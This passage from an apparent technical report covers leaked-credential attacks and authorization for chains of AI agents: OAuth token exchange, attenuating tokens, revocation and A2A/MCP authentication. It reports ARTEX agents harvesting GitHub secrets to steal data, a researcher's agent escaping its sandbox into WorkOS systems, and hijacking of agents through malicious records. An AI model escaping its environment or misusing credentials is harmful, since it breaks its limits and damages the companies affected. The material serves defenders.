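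These averages probably understate how long a thief could use a 90-day key. A developer may save a key in the wrong file the day they create it, which could give a thief nearly the full 90 days. Many keys also have no expiry date, so $L$ has no limit for them.

The calculation is also misleading if the thief can renew the credential. A ten-minute access token offers little protection when the thief also has the refresh token or the client secret. The company should therefore base the calculation on the lifetime of the longest-lived credential that the thief can use to obtain others.

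Responding to a credential theft can take days. In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft, used to connect to its customers' Salesforce accounts. They copied data from hundreds of companies' accounts. Google's investigators traced the activity back to 8 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, so the first victims were exposed for about 12 days. Sender-constrained tokens would have helped only if the attackers could not also use Drift's private keys.

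### The ARTEX intrusions

ARTEX is software for penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026, and attackers began using it within weeks. Its author closed the source code in October, but by then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies.

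Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Their agents then signed in as those applications and acted inside the companies that owned the applications. In one case, an agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud vault, five minutes after it started searching GitHub.

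That case has become the best-known fact about ARTEX, but Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* adds that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general without naming ARTEX, although several other press accounts connect it to ARTEX.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued its own warning on 13 November. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the FBI found several groups had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other targets. One account of the FBI alert mentions intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) gives the same figure for a single group in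 Microsoft's research, so the two reports may overlap.

Most companies take much longer than five minutes to respond. The five minutes also included the agent's search, so the company had even less time between the agent's discovery of the secret and the first theft of data. Revocation would have prevented that theft only if the company had, in that time, detected the sign-in, cancelled the secret and stopped any tokens already issued from it.

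A short lifetime can help more, but only if it applies to the right credential. Suppose a thief needs five minutes to take data with a stolen credential. If the theft happens at a random moment, a ten-minute token will last long enough half the time, and a 90-day key about 99.996% of the time. But the agent in Microsoft's case found a client secret, not an access token, and could use it to obtain new tokens. Ten-minute tokens and DPoP would not have stopped the agent, because the authorization server would have treated it as the real application.

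Having no client secret at all would have been the best protection. Infobae reports that Microsoft advises companies to use *managed identities* where their services support them. The cloud platform then recognises the application and supplies its credentials, so developers don't need to save any in their code. For applications that can't switch yet, Microsoft recommends storing secrets safely, renewing them, limiting their lifetime and giving each application only the permissions it needs.

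The first secret may also lead to others. Help Net Security reports that the attackers' agents took more secrets from Key Vault, as well as storage keys and API keys for AI services. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's security team found a campaign that stole keys for AI models and used them to pay for further credential hunting. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* (in Japanese) describes another ARTEX case, in which attackers added a new credential to an application and gave the application the highest administrator role. Cancelling the original secret would not have ended their access. An intrusion can therefore last longer than the exposure window, which measures how long one credential works.

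Stolen application credentials can also let an attacker do a lot of damage quickly. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who used two applications' accounts in one company's cloud. The intruder spent about 15.5 hours mapping the company's systems with one account and used the other to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, mostly within seven minutes. Most of the targeted storage accounts disappeared, but deletion locks saved some of the data. One application's secret had appeared in a public GitHub issue, but Microsoft could not confirm that the intruder got in that way.

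None of this requires new kinds of attack. Microsoft (2025) had already described a Chinese group, Silk Typhoon, that found leaked company passwords on sites such as GitHub and signed in with them. Agents have made this work faster, and they let attackers search more code with fewer people.

### How easily an agent finds leaked secrets

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes a small experiment on this in its Help Net Security article, *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. The researchers built a simulated GitHub repository (a store of a project's code and its past versions) and planted nine credentials in settings files, old versions and side branches. They then gave the repository to a version of ARTEX that had no dedicated tool for finding secrets.

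Some prompts asked the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. In every run in which the agent investigated, it started searching for credentials within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine. It also recovered a key that the researchers had deleted in the next version of the code. A repository keeps its old versions, so a secret deleted from the current version can still be found in an earlier one.

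The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an agent with ordinary developer tools can find most of the secrets in one small repository, even when nobody mentions them. The article doesn't give the number of runs, and the result covers only those in which the agent investigated. The model also declined to use the credentials it found, so the test doesn't measure how often such an agent could complete an intrusion. The experiment didn't include a comparison with an ordinary secret scanner, so it can't show that agents find more than older tools do.

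The weakness GitGuardian describes is easy to check, and Microsoft's cases show attackers exploiting it. GitGuardian's wider counts are more worrying if they are right, though the company has a commercial interest in making leaked secrets look dangerous. It reports finding 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, up 34% from 2024. It also retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026, over three years later.

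### Finding and replacing leaked credentials

A company can shorten the detection delay by searching for its own exposed secrets. Infobae reports that GitHub scans public repositories for free, including past versions and related comments, and sends an alert when it finds a credential. GitGuardian recommends searching developers' personal projects, internal chat and support tickets as well, because a key in a personal project gives the same access as one in the company's main product.

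Another method is to plant fake credentials, known as *honeytokens*. The company might leave a fake seller's key in the purchasing agent's settings folder. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to sign in with it almost certainly means someone has been reading files they shouldn't. According to @IT, Microsoft found that honeytokens and other decoys gave accurate warnings of ARTEX attacks and reduced attack traffic. Honeytokens can't help if the thief finds the real key first and never tries the fake one.

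The next step is *rotation*, which means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one. For a routine change, the company creates the new key, switches every program to it, checks that they all work and only then cancels the old key. This requires a list of the programs that use the key. Without one, an administrator may hesitate to cancel a stolen key for fear of breaking something. But if a thief has a key that can spend money or read sensitive data, the company should usually cancel it at once and accept that some laptop orders will fail.

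A leaked credential still needs to be rotated after the leaked copy is deleted, because someone may already have it. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes a possible example. In May 2026, attackers used stolen secrets from Microsoft's GitHub automation to publish malicious software packages. The packages were soon removed, but Microsoft apparently never rotated the secrets, and the same attackers seem to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories.

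After cancelling the key, the company still has to look for anything the thief created with it. GitGuardian suggests checking the logs for new keys, accounts and permissions. Help Net Security reports that a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS. WorkOS then rotated the credentials of every service connected to its internal tools and blocked those tools from the internet.

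Much of this must be automated if the company wants to respond in minutes. A program can cancel a key as soon as a scanner confirms that it is public, whereas a request to an administrator may wait over a weekend. Automatic cancellation will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but that is easier to accept when programs can get new credentials by themselves, which is another advantage of short-lived tokens and managed identities.

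Cancelling the purchasing agent's credential may also leave other agents with the authority it has already passed to them. The supplier-checking agent, for example, could still hold a valid token for the database.

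## Passing limited authority from a person to a chain of agents

The supplier-checking agent holds that token because the employee gave some authority to the purchasing agent, which passed part of it on. *Delegation* means passing part of one's authority to another actor, which then acts on one's behalf. *Attenuation* is the rule that authority can only shrink when it is passed on.

### From consent to an access token

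OAuth handles the step from the employee to the purchasing agent. The employee approves the requested scopes in a browser, and the authorization server sends back a code through the browser that works once and expires quickly. The purchasing agent's program sends this code directly to the server, proves that it made the original request and receives the access token. This keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it. Anyone else who copies the code can't exchange it for a token without the same proof.

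Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that a scope limits what an application may do for a user, while the service still decides what that user may do. If the employee has no right to order laptops, the service should refuse the application's order, even if the employee consented to a token with an ordering scope.

Ibrahim and Li also consider OAuth a poor fit for chains of agents. A token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, an agent may come up with actions that no scope lists, and each further agent needs another token.

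### Exchanging a token for the next agent

If the purchasing agent forwarded its ordering token to the supplier-checking agent, the supplier-checking agent could place orders too. Token exchange lets the supplier-checking agent get its own token with narrower permissions. The standard for this is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, or RFC 8693 (Jones, 2020).

In the laptop order, the supplier-checking agent receives a token with the purchasing agent's question. It sends that token to the authorization server as the *subject token*, which represents the person the work is for. It also sends an *actor token*, which represents the agent that will use the new token. The server validates both tokens and can issue a token like this one for the supplier database.

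| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The employee |
| Current actor | The supplier-checking agent |
| Earlier actor | The purchasing agent |
| Service | The supplier database |
| Scope | Read suppliers |

The supplier-checking agent should request access to one service at a time. A request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service, so requesting "read" at the database and "order" at the ordering system together would also request "order" at the database. The server should also authenticate the agent exchanging the token, because otherwise a thief with one token could exchange it for others.

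A server that receives only the subject token can't record a delegation, but it can still issue a token for *impersonation*, which identifies only the employee. The database then can't distinguish the agent from the employee, the same problem that borrowed logins cause.

RFC 8693 places the earlier actors inside the current actor's entry, with the oldest innermost. It describes them as "informational only", and a service must not use them in access decisions. The database may therefore consider the employee and the supplier-checking agent, but it may not refuse the request because the purchasing agent appears in the history. A company that distrusts the purchasing agent has to stop the chain earlier, when the authorization server decides whether to make the exchange. The employee's token can help the server decide by listing who may act for the employee.

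Two newer drafts, neither of them a standard, would make the history more useful. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that RFC 8693 does not define how to preserve and validate the path across several exchanges. They propose six formats for doing so, some of which hide part of the chain from the recipient. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a consistent way to record actors across different types of token.

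### The intersection rule

An agent's effective authority should be whatever the user's permissions, the organisation's policy and every grant in the chain all allow. If $U$ is the set of actions the user may take, $P$ is the set that policy allows agents to take, and $G_1, \ldots, G_n$ are the grants down to the $n$th agent, then that agent's authority is

$$A_n = U \cap P \cap G_1 \cap \cdots \cap G_n.$$

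This follows from Zhou and Zhang's account, in which a grant is part of the user's authority, limited by organisational policy. Ibrahim and Li's system works similarly. It adds delegation checks to a company's existing access rules, and a request must pass both.

Suppose the employee may read supplier and payroll records and place orders of up to 50,000 dollars. Company policy bars agents from accessing payroll and from placing orders above 20,000 dollars. The employee authorizes the purchasing agent to read supplier records and place orders of up to 15,000 dollars. The purchasing agent authorizes the supplier-checking agent only to read supplier records.

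| | Read suppliers | Read payroll | Largest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's permissions | Yes | Yes | $50,000 |
| Company policy for agents | Yes | No | $20,000 |
| Grant to the purchasing agent | Yes | No | $15,000 |
| **Purchasing agent's authority** | **Yes** | **No** | **$15,000** |
| Grant to the supplier-checking agent | Yes | No | None |
| **Supplier-checking agent's authority** | **Yes** | **No** | **None** |

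The rule limits the damage from a bad grant. If the employee accidentally granted the purchasing agent payroll access and authority to order up to 25,000 dollars, the agent would still have no payroll access and could order only up to 20,000 dollars. If a malicious supplier record hijacked the purchasing agent, the agent could not authorize another agent to order more than its own limit of 15,000 dollars.

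The result also depends on when the company calculates it. Suppose a manager cuts the employee's limit to 10,000 dollars after the server has issued a token that permits 15,000. The agent's limit should fall too, but an ordering system that relies on the token alone will accept the old limit until the token expires. The system should therefore check the employee's current permissions with each order, or the token should last only a few minutes.

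Each limit also has to reach the system that enforces it. An ordinary "create orders" scope doesn't include a spending limit, so an ordering system that receives only that scope will accept an 18,000-dollar order. The token must include the limit, or a program in front of the ordering system must check each order against it.

Even then, the rule applies to each order separately. Two copies of the purchasing agent could each spend 15,000 dollars on the same job and together exceed the employee's intended total. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which each copy reserves part of the total before ordering. Checking what remains and reserving it have to be a single step, so that two copies can't claim the same money. A retry should reuse the original order's identifier so that the seller can recognise a duplicate. Duplicates are harder to recognise with agents than with ordinary programs,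 because an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or choosing another seller.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

In token exchange, the authorization server has to issue every narrower token. An *attenuating token* lets the agent that holds it add restrictions without contacting the server, and cryptography prevents the next agent from removing them.

*Macaroons*, a format from 2014, do this with HMAC, a function that combines a key with some data to produce a short value. Nobody can feasibly compute the value without the key, or recover the key from the value. The ordering system has a secret key $k$ and gives the token an identifier $n$. For restrictions $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, the signatures are

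$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, n), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The token contains $n$, the restrictions and only the latest signature. Suppose $c_1$ is "read suppliers, or order up to 15,000 dollars". The purchasing agent adds $c_2$, "read suppliers only", computes $s_2$ from $s_1$, and sends the new token to the supplier-checking agent. The service that receives the token recomputes the chain from $k$ and checks every restriction.

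The supplier-checking agent can't remove $c_2$, because it would need $s_1$, which it can't compute from $s_2$. It could add a looser restriction, such as "order up to 50,000 dollars", but $c_1$ and $c_2$ would still apply because a request must satisfy every restriction in the token. The employee's limits and the company's policy can be restrictions in the same token, or the service can check them separately.

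Every service that verifies a macaroon needs $k$, and with $k$ it could also make new tokens. This may be acceptable inside one company, but not between a company and an outside seller. *Biscuit* is a newer format that uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which contains a fresh public key, and the holder receives the matching private key to sign the next block. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain but cannot use that key to issue tokens. Biscuit also uses Datalog, a logic language, for its restrictions, so they can include more complicated conditions.

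Neither format restricts what an agent does with its other credentials. If the supplier-checking agent has a separate key to the ordering system, the restrictions in this token will not stop it from placing an order.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) defines the Agent Identity Protocol, which builds on Biscuit. The protocol works over ordinary web requests and the two main agent protocols, MCP for tools and A2A for other agents. A long-lived agent gets an identifier based on its organisation's web domain, while a short-lived agent uses its public key, so nobody has to register it.

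The first block of an AIP token records who started the job, the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block that records the next agent, its narrower limits and the reason for the delegation. In one of Prakash's examples, the person's system permits the use of all tools and spending of up to five dollars. The first agent permits the next to search, browse and spend up to 50 cents, and that agent permits the last to search and spend up to ten cents. The last agent can then add a completion block with the cost, here three cents, and a fingerprint of the result. Completion blocks are self-reported by default, but the delegating agent or an outsider can countersign them.

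The spending limits do not cap what the agents spend in total. A delegation block cannot raise the limit, but the token does not record how much the agents have already spent. An agent with a ten-cent limit could pass it to two others, and each could spend the full ten cents. Prakash leaves it to the software that runs the agents to enforce the total.

Prakash measured the time AIP adds to a job. In calls to a tool over a local web connection, the single-step token added 0.22 milliseconds and the chained token 0.18. In a larger test, one agent delegated to another, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, AIP took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or about 0.09%, because the models took nearly all the time. A token with five delegations was under 2.5 kilobytes, and verifying it took less than a millisecond.

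The security test ran six types of attack 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while an ordinary signed token rejected four of the six types. The two that only AIP caught were exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the reason blank. Both break rules that AIP itself introduced, so its advantage is smaller than it appears. An agent can also get around the rule requiring a reason by writing a false one.

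The low overhead seems more convincing, since signature checks are much faster than language model calls. However, Prakash ran every test on one computer and did not compare AIP with a real OAuth system. AIP also has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that expire in less than an hour, which is still too long if a hijacked agent is already placing orders.

### Extending OAuth inside and between companies

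*Transaction tokens* instead fix the details of a job when it enters a company's systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a central service that exchanges the incoming access token for a short-lived signed token, which records the user, the purpose and details that must not change. For the laptop order, these details could include the quantity and the 15,000-dollar limit. Each program passes the token on unmodified, so no program in the middle can change the quantity from ten laptops to twenty.

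This works well for a fixed sequence of programs. In a chain of agents, it gives the supplier-checking agent the same authority as the purchasing agent unless someone narrows the token. The draft allows the central service to issue a replacement token with a smaller scope, but never a larger one. If the service can't determine the original token's scope, it must refuse the request.

Transaction tokens have no built-in protection against reuse by a thief, so under the draft they are expected to last minutes at most. A service can also refuse repeated transaction identifiers, as with DPoP proofs, but this is difficult when the service runs as many copies that don't share records.

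They are also valid only within one trust domain. When a job continues in another company's systems, the draft recommends a separate method of identity chaining. The IETF sought final comments on that method until 11 May 2026.

Transaction tokens are close to becoming a standard but were still a draft in July 2026. The IETF OAuth working group's last call for comments ended on 10 April. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add a field that identifies the agent, but in May it was an individual proposal that the working group had not adopted.

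Another draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), covers access to services outside the company. It uses the identity provider that already handles the company's single sign-on. If the employee signs in to both the purchasing application and the seller's site through the company, the purchasing application gives the identity provider evidence of the employee's login and receives a signed grant for the seller. The seller's authorization server checks the grant and returns its own access token.

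The employee doesn't have to approve a new connection at every seller, and the company can apply its policy before issuing the grant. But the seller must already trust the company's identity provider, so this doesn't work with a shop the agent has just discovered. The OAuth working group owned the draft in May 2026 and had it on the agenda for its July IETF meeting.

Tobin South and co-authors proposed a broader framework in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). An ordinary login uses a token that identifies the user. The framework adds a token that describes the agent and a delegation token in which the user authorizes that agent within stated limits. A service can therefore check the user, the agent and the link between them. The paper also suggests turning a user's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that a person can review.

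The paper's proposed design is still research, not a standard. Its main advantage is that companies could keep their existing login systems. However, Ibrahim and Li object that delegation tokens, like other OAuth tokens, can't adapt once issued.

### When nobody knows what the job will need

The intersection rule depends on the employee being able to write a sensible grant at the start. That is easy for ten standard laptops, but a request to "sort out equipment for the new office" could require floor plans, staff lists or a contract with a furniture company.

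Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing the job in stages. The employee first grants enough access to explore, such as permission to read catalogues and floor plans. The agent then looks for a plan $\pi$ that meets the required quality and satisfies

$$A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

where $A(\pi)$ is the authority the plan needs and $G$ is the current grant. If it finds none, it asks for a specific extension. The order matters because a system that only minimises permissions for the agent's first plan may grant everything an intrusive plan needs, even when a less intrusive plan would have worked.

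The extension must come from someone with the authority to give it. The agent can look up an approved seller's address in a company directory. But if a supplier's record contains a request to order from a second seller as well, that request can't extend the grant, even if it looks relevant.

Limiting the resources an agent may access can also be easier than listing every action it may take. Ibrahim and Li give the example of letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets. The office agent could use any tool on the new office's files but have no access to payroll.

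Temporary permissions should end when the subtask that needed them ends. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, which withdraws an agent's token as soon as the subtask finishes. This prevents an agent from accumulating permissions through a series of individually reasonable requests.

### Agents that serve several people

Suppose a finance manager and the employee both use the supplier-checking agent, but only the manager may read suppliers' bank details. If the agent runs under one account with everyone's combined permissions, the employee could get the bank details by asking the agent for them.

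The company should calculate the intersection separately for each request. The agent would use a token that identifies the manager when the manager asks a question, and one that identifies the employee when the employee asks. The database could then refuse the agent's request in one case and accept it in the other.

Even with separate tokens, an agent that saves the bank details in its memory while working for the manager might repeat them to the employee without contacting the database again. Saved results therefore need access rules too, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a saved copy can outlast a user's access to the original. In a group chat, the safest approach is for the agent to use only information that everyone in the chat may read.

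### An agent that nobody can verify

The supplier-checking agent may need a credit rating from an outside agent that has no credential the company can check. An authorization server can't validate the outside agent's actor token, so it can refuse to issue that agent a token. The supplier-checking agent could still share its own token with the outside agent. Requests to the database would then appear to come from the supplier-checking agent alone, and the record of the chain would omit the outside agent. A sender-constrained token would make this kind of sharing harder.

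Usually the outside agent doesn't need authority. The supplier-checking agent can send it the seller's name without a token and treat the reply as untrusted information, and then remains the last accountable actor. If the outside agent must read a company record, a token that covers only that record and expires in a few minutes would limit the damage from misuse.

A fully verified chain can still contain a bad agent. Prakash says AIP cannot prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has, or agents from colluding while staying within theirs. In these cases, the signatures only help investigators see who delegated to whom.

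### Withdrawing one delegation from a network

A chain becomes a network when several agents delegate to the same agent. Suppose the purchasing agent and an invoice agent both delegate to the supplier-checking agent, which delegates to a credit agent outside the company. If the company withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation, the supplier-checking agent should still be able to work for the invoice agent.

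Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose authority. They treat the network as a graph $G$, in which each link is a delegation, and let $\text{reach}(G)$ be the agents that can trace a path back to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing the link $e$ should remove

$$T(e,G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

These are the agents whose paths all used $e$. In the example, the invoice agent still provides a path, so no agent loses authority. Without the invoice agent, both the supplier-checking agent and the credit agent would lose theirs.

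Simpler methods cancel too many agents or too few. One common method cancels the helper and everything below it, which would interrupt the invoice agent's work. Another cancels only agents within the company, which would leave the outside credit agent active even when it has no remaining path.

The company also has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. Removing both the purchasing agent's link and the invoice agent's link should cut off the supplier-checking agent and the credit agent, but removing either link alone cuts off no one. A program that calculates the two results separately and then combines them would therefore cut off no one. Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases in randomly generated networks.

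They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of single links. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn link gave the right result 35.7% of the time, and cancelling only within one organisation did so 49.0%. VERA was always right because the test used VERA's own formula as the correct answer. The other percentages depend on workflows that the researchers chose, so they don't show how often real companies would have the problem. Shared helpers do seem common, however. In 31 of 47 workflow graphs from other developers' LangGraph applications, at least two steps led to the same next step.

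In VERA, organisations sign each delegation and withdrawal, so another company can check the result without contacting a central server. For a network of 2,000 agents, calculating who loses authority took about two milliseconds, and verifying the signed evidence took just under half a second. VERA does not deliver the withdrawals, so a company that hasn't received one will keep accepting the withdrawn authority.

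VERA's rule also assumes that any one path is enough to authorize an agent. It would need a different formula if two managers had to authorize an agent together, or if each path permitted only certain tasks. The second case applies to the supplier-checking agent, which remains active for invoices after the purchasing agent's delegation ends and could use that authority to finish the cancelled laptop job. Separate tokens for each task would prevent this.

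Revoking the purchasing agent's token may not cancel the token that the supplier-checking agent obtained with it, because RFC 8693 does not create a tight link between the old token and the new one. The authorization server has to record which token was exchanged for which, or issue tokens that expire within minutes.

Revocation also can't undo what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation can block future reads of the supplier database but can't recall a price list that an agent has sent to a rival. Suppose the purchasing agent sends an order for 14,900 dollars, the seller's reply never arrives, and the company then withdraws the grant. The agent can no longer retry, but the seller may have accepted the original order. The company has to ask the seller whether it did, and should keep the 14,900 dollars reserved until it gets an answer.

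## Setting up authenticated channels between agents

The supplier-checking agent can apply a grant or a withdrawal only if it knows which agent is contacting it. The purchasing agent also needs to know that it is contacting the real supplier-checking agent, because an impostor could recommend a fraudulent seller. The two agents therefore need a channel that authenticates both of them.

### One message from discovery to close

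The purchasing agent's question passes through six stages.

1. **Discovery.** The purchasing agent looks up the supplier-checking agent's address and the types of credential it accepts.
2. **Authentication.** Each agent proves its identity to the other.
3. **Permission to make contact.** The supplier-checking agent, or a service working for it, checks whether the purchasing agent may contact it at all.
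4. **Request.** The purchasing agent asks which sellers are suitable and attaches an access token. The supplier-checking agent checks the token before it starts work.
5. **Reply.** The supplier-checking agent sends its answer over the same connection.
6. **End.** The agents close the connection and delete the keys they made for it. If the token is still valid, the purchasing agent can open a new connection and use it again.

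Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, can handle the authentication. The two agents exchange fresh public values that let both of them, but not an eavesdropper, compute the same secret keys. The supplier-checking agent then presents its certificate and signs a record of the exchange with the matching private key. On most websites only the server does this, but in *mutual TLS* the purchasing agent does it too, for example with its SPIFFE certificate. From then on, the agents encrypt every message and add a value that lets the receiver detect any change to it.

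As long as the private keys stay secret, this channel guarantees who is at the other end and that nobody has read or altered the messages in transit. Their content may still be unsafe to act on, because TLS doesn't check whether a message, such as a supplier's record, contains malicious instructions.

TLS's guarantees also cover only the connection. Companies often end the encryption at a proxy in front of the agent's program, and whoever runs the proxy can read the messages. Nor does TLS let one side prove to an outsider what the other sent, because both sides hold the keys that protect the messages and either could have produced any message in the log. If the company might have to show a court what a seller's agent promised, it should require that agent to sign the offer.

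### How A2A agents find and authenticate each other

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages between agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as an open standard for independent agents that may use different software and may not reveal their internal workings. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The protocol has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which reports that more than 150 organisations support it.

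A2A agents find each other through an *Agent Card*, a file that describes one agent. The company can publish the supplier-checking agent's card at a fixed path on its web domain, or the purchasing agent can get the card from a registry. According to Google Cloud, the card's fields include the agent's name, address, provider and skills, the security schemes it accepts, and any signatures on the card.

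A2A has no credential format. According to VIPS, agents authenticate with OAuth tokens, API keys or mutual TLS, and the card specifies which of these the caller needs. If the supplier-checking agent accepts OAuth tokens, its card specifies the authorization server and scopes. The purchasing agent gets a token from that server and attaches it to its request. *A2A*, a set of notes in Chinese on the protocol's documentation, adds that the specification doesn't cover how agents get their credentials, and that the receiving agent should check the credential on every request.

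Version 1.0 of the protocol includes a way to verify signed cards, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. The signer first converts the card to a standard form, so that harmless differences in layout don't break the signature. Signatures are most useful for cards from a registry, because someone there could have changed the address. But they are optional, and Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a checklist for website owners, accepts unsigned cards. The checklist also looks for cards signed with an example key from a published standard, because anyone can look up the private half of such a key and sign a false card.

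The publisher of an Agent Card chooses what it says, even when the card is properly signed. Prakash describes the identities in these cards as self-declared and unattested. An attacker could register a convincing domain, publish a card there for a "supplier checker" and sign it correctly. The purchasing agent therefore needs a list of the domains or signing keys that the company trusts.

According to Lin (2026) in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, A2A leaves whoever runs the agents to choose which cards to trust. They must also validate credentials, match each caller to the right customer account and restrict which remote agents are reachable. In the laptop order, A2A can deliver the purchasing agent's token, but the company must decide whether that token allows the agent to ask about suppliers.

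### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects agents to tools and data. The company could put its supplier database behind an MCP server, and the supplier-checking agent's program would be the client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how a client gets access over the web:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata file, usually with the scope the client needs, such as reading suppliers.
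2. The client reads the file to find the authorization server, then looks up how that server works.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, and the user approves the access in a browser.
4. The client exchanges the resulting code for an access token. Its request must specify which MCP server the token is for.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server.

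An MCP server must not accept a token meant for another service or pass on the tokens it receives. If the supplier-checking agent sends a token to the database's MCP server, that server must not forward it to the payroll system. When the server needs to use another service, it has to get a separate token.

Step 3 is difficult when the client and the authorization server have never interacted. A *Client ID Metadata Document* solves this by using a web address as the client's identifier. The client's developer publishes a file at that address that describes the client and lists where the authorization server may send users after they approve access. The authorization server fetches the file and checks the request against it, so nobody has to register the client in advance. The November 2025 revision introduced these documents, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification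 Update* (2026). The July 2026 revision recommends them and deprecates the older method, in which each client registered itself automatically with each authorization server.

The document shows that whoever controls the web address has published those details, but not which software is making the request. If the document lets the authorization server send the approval code to a program on the user's computer, another program there could use the same identifier and try to collect the code. Many copies of an agent can also share the identifier, just as they can share a SPIFFE ID.

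A client that uses several authorization servers could send its authorization code to the wrong one. The July revision therefore recommends that authorization servers identify themselves in the response that contains the code. If a server does so, the client must compare the name with the one it recorded at the start and stop unless the two match exactly.

Permissions can accumulate during a long job. If the supplier-checking agent needs to add a note to a record, the MCP server can reject its read-only token and specify the missing scope. The client should then request a token with the new scope and all the scopes it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a way to support work that spans many systems and needs more privileges along the way. Combining the scopes avoids repeated approvals, but an agent that needed write access for one minute may keep it for the rest of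 the job. The company can prevent this by having the authorization server issue a separate, short-lived token for the note.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that MCP no longer has sessions or an opening handshake, and that each request has to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Since there is no session to close, the agent's access lasts until its token expires or the server stops accepting the token. A server that needs to remember something between requests gives the client a reference called a *handle*, which the client sends back later. The server should still check the token each time, or any agent that copied the handle might reach the same data.

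If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must repeat the request under a new identifier. Because the request identifier changes, a seller can't use it to recognise a duplicate laptop order, so the order needs its own identifier.

### What MCP leaves open, and the scan of 2,000 servers

Authorization is optional in MCP. The specification leaves the authorization server's design to others, and the developer of each MCP server decides what its scopes mean. The standard request uses a bearer token, not a sender-constrained one. For tools that run as local programs, the specification advises taking credentials from the program's environment, where a hijacked agent may be able to read them.

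Because authorization is optional, a server can follow the specification and still let anyone in. In 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. Prakash credits Knostic with a broader, popular claim that the scan found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers.

The result is still bad. If the 119 servers tested were a random sample, at least 97% of the others would probably be open too. But nobody tested all 2,000, and a server that lists its tools without a login might still require one to use them. The scan also left out servers on private networks.

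It is also a poor guide to MCP servers in late 2026, because the protocol has changed since. Prakash dates MCP's adoption of OAuth 2.1 to 2026, but the November 2025 revision already required authorization servers to implement it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Better rules don't protect a server whose operator leaves authorization off, so a company should test its own servers by sending each one a request without a token.

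### SAGA: permission to contact an agent

A2A lets an agent specify which credentials it accepts, but has no standard way for the agent's owner to list who may contact it. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that adds such a list. As Zhou and Zhang note in their survey, SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow. A central service called the Provider decides whether two agents may make contact. The receiving agent then checks each request itself, and the messages don't pass through the Provider.

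A person registers with the Provider, which verifies their identity through an outside service. The person then registers each agent and signs its address and public keys. For an agent that others will contact, such as the supplier-checking agent, the person also uploads a batch of signed *one-time keys*. The Provider stores the public halves of these keys, and the agent keeps the private halves.

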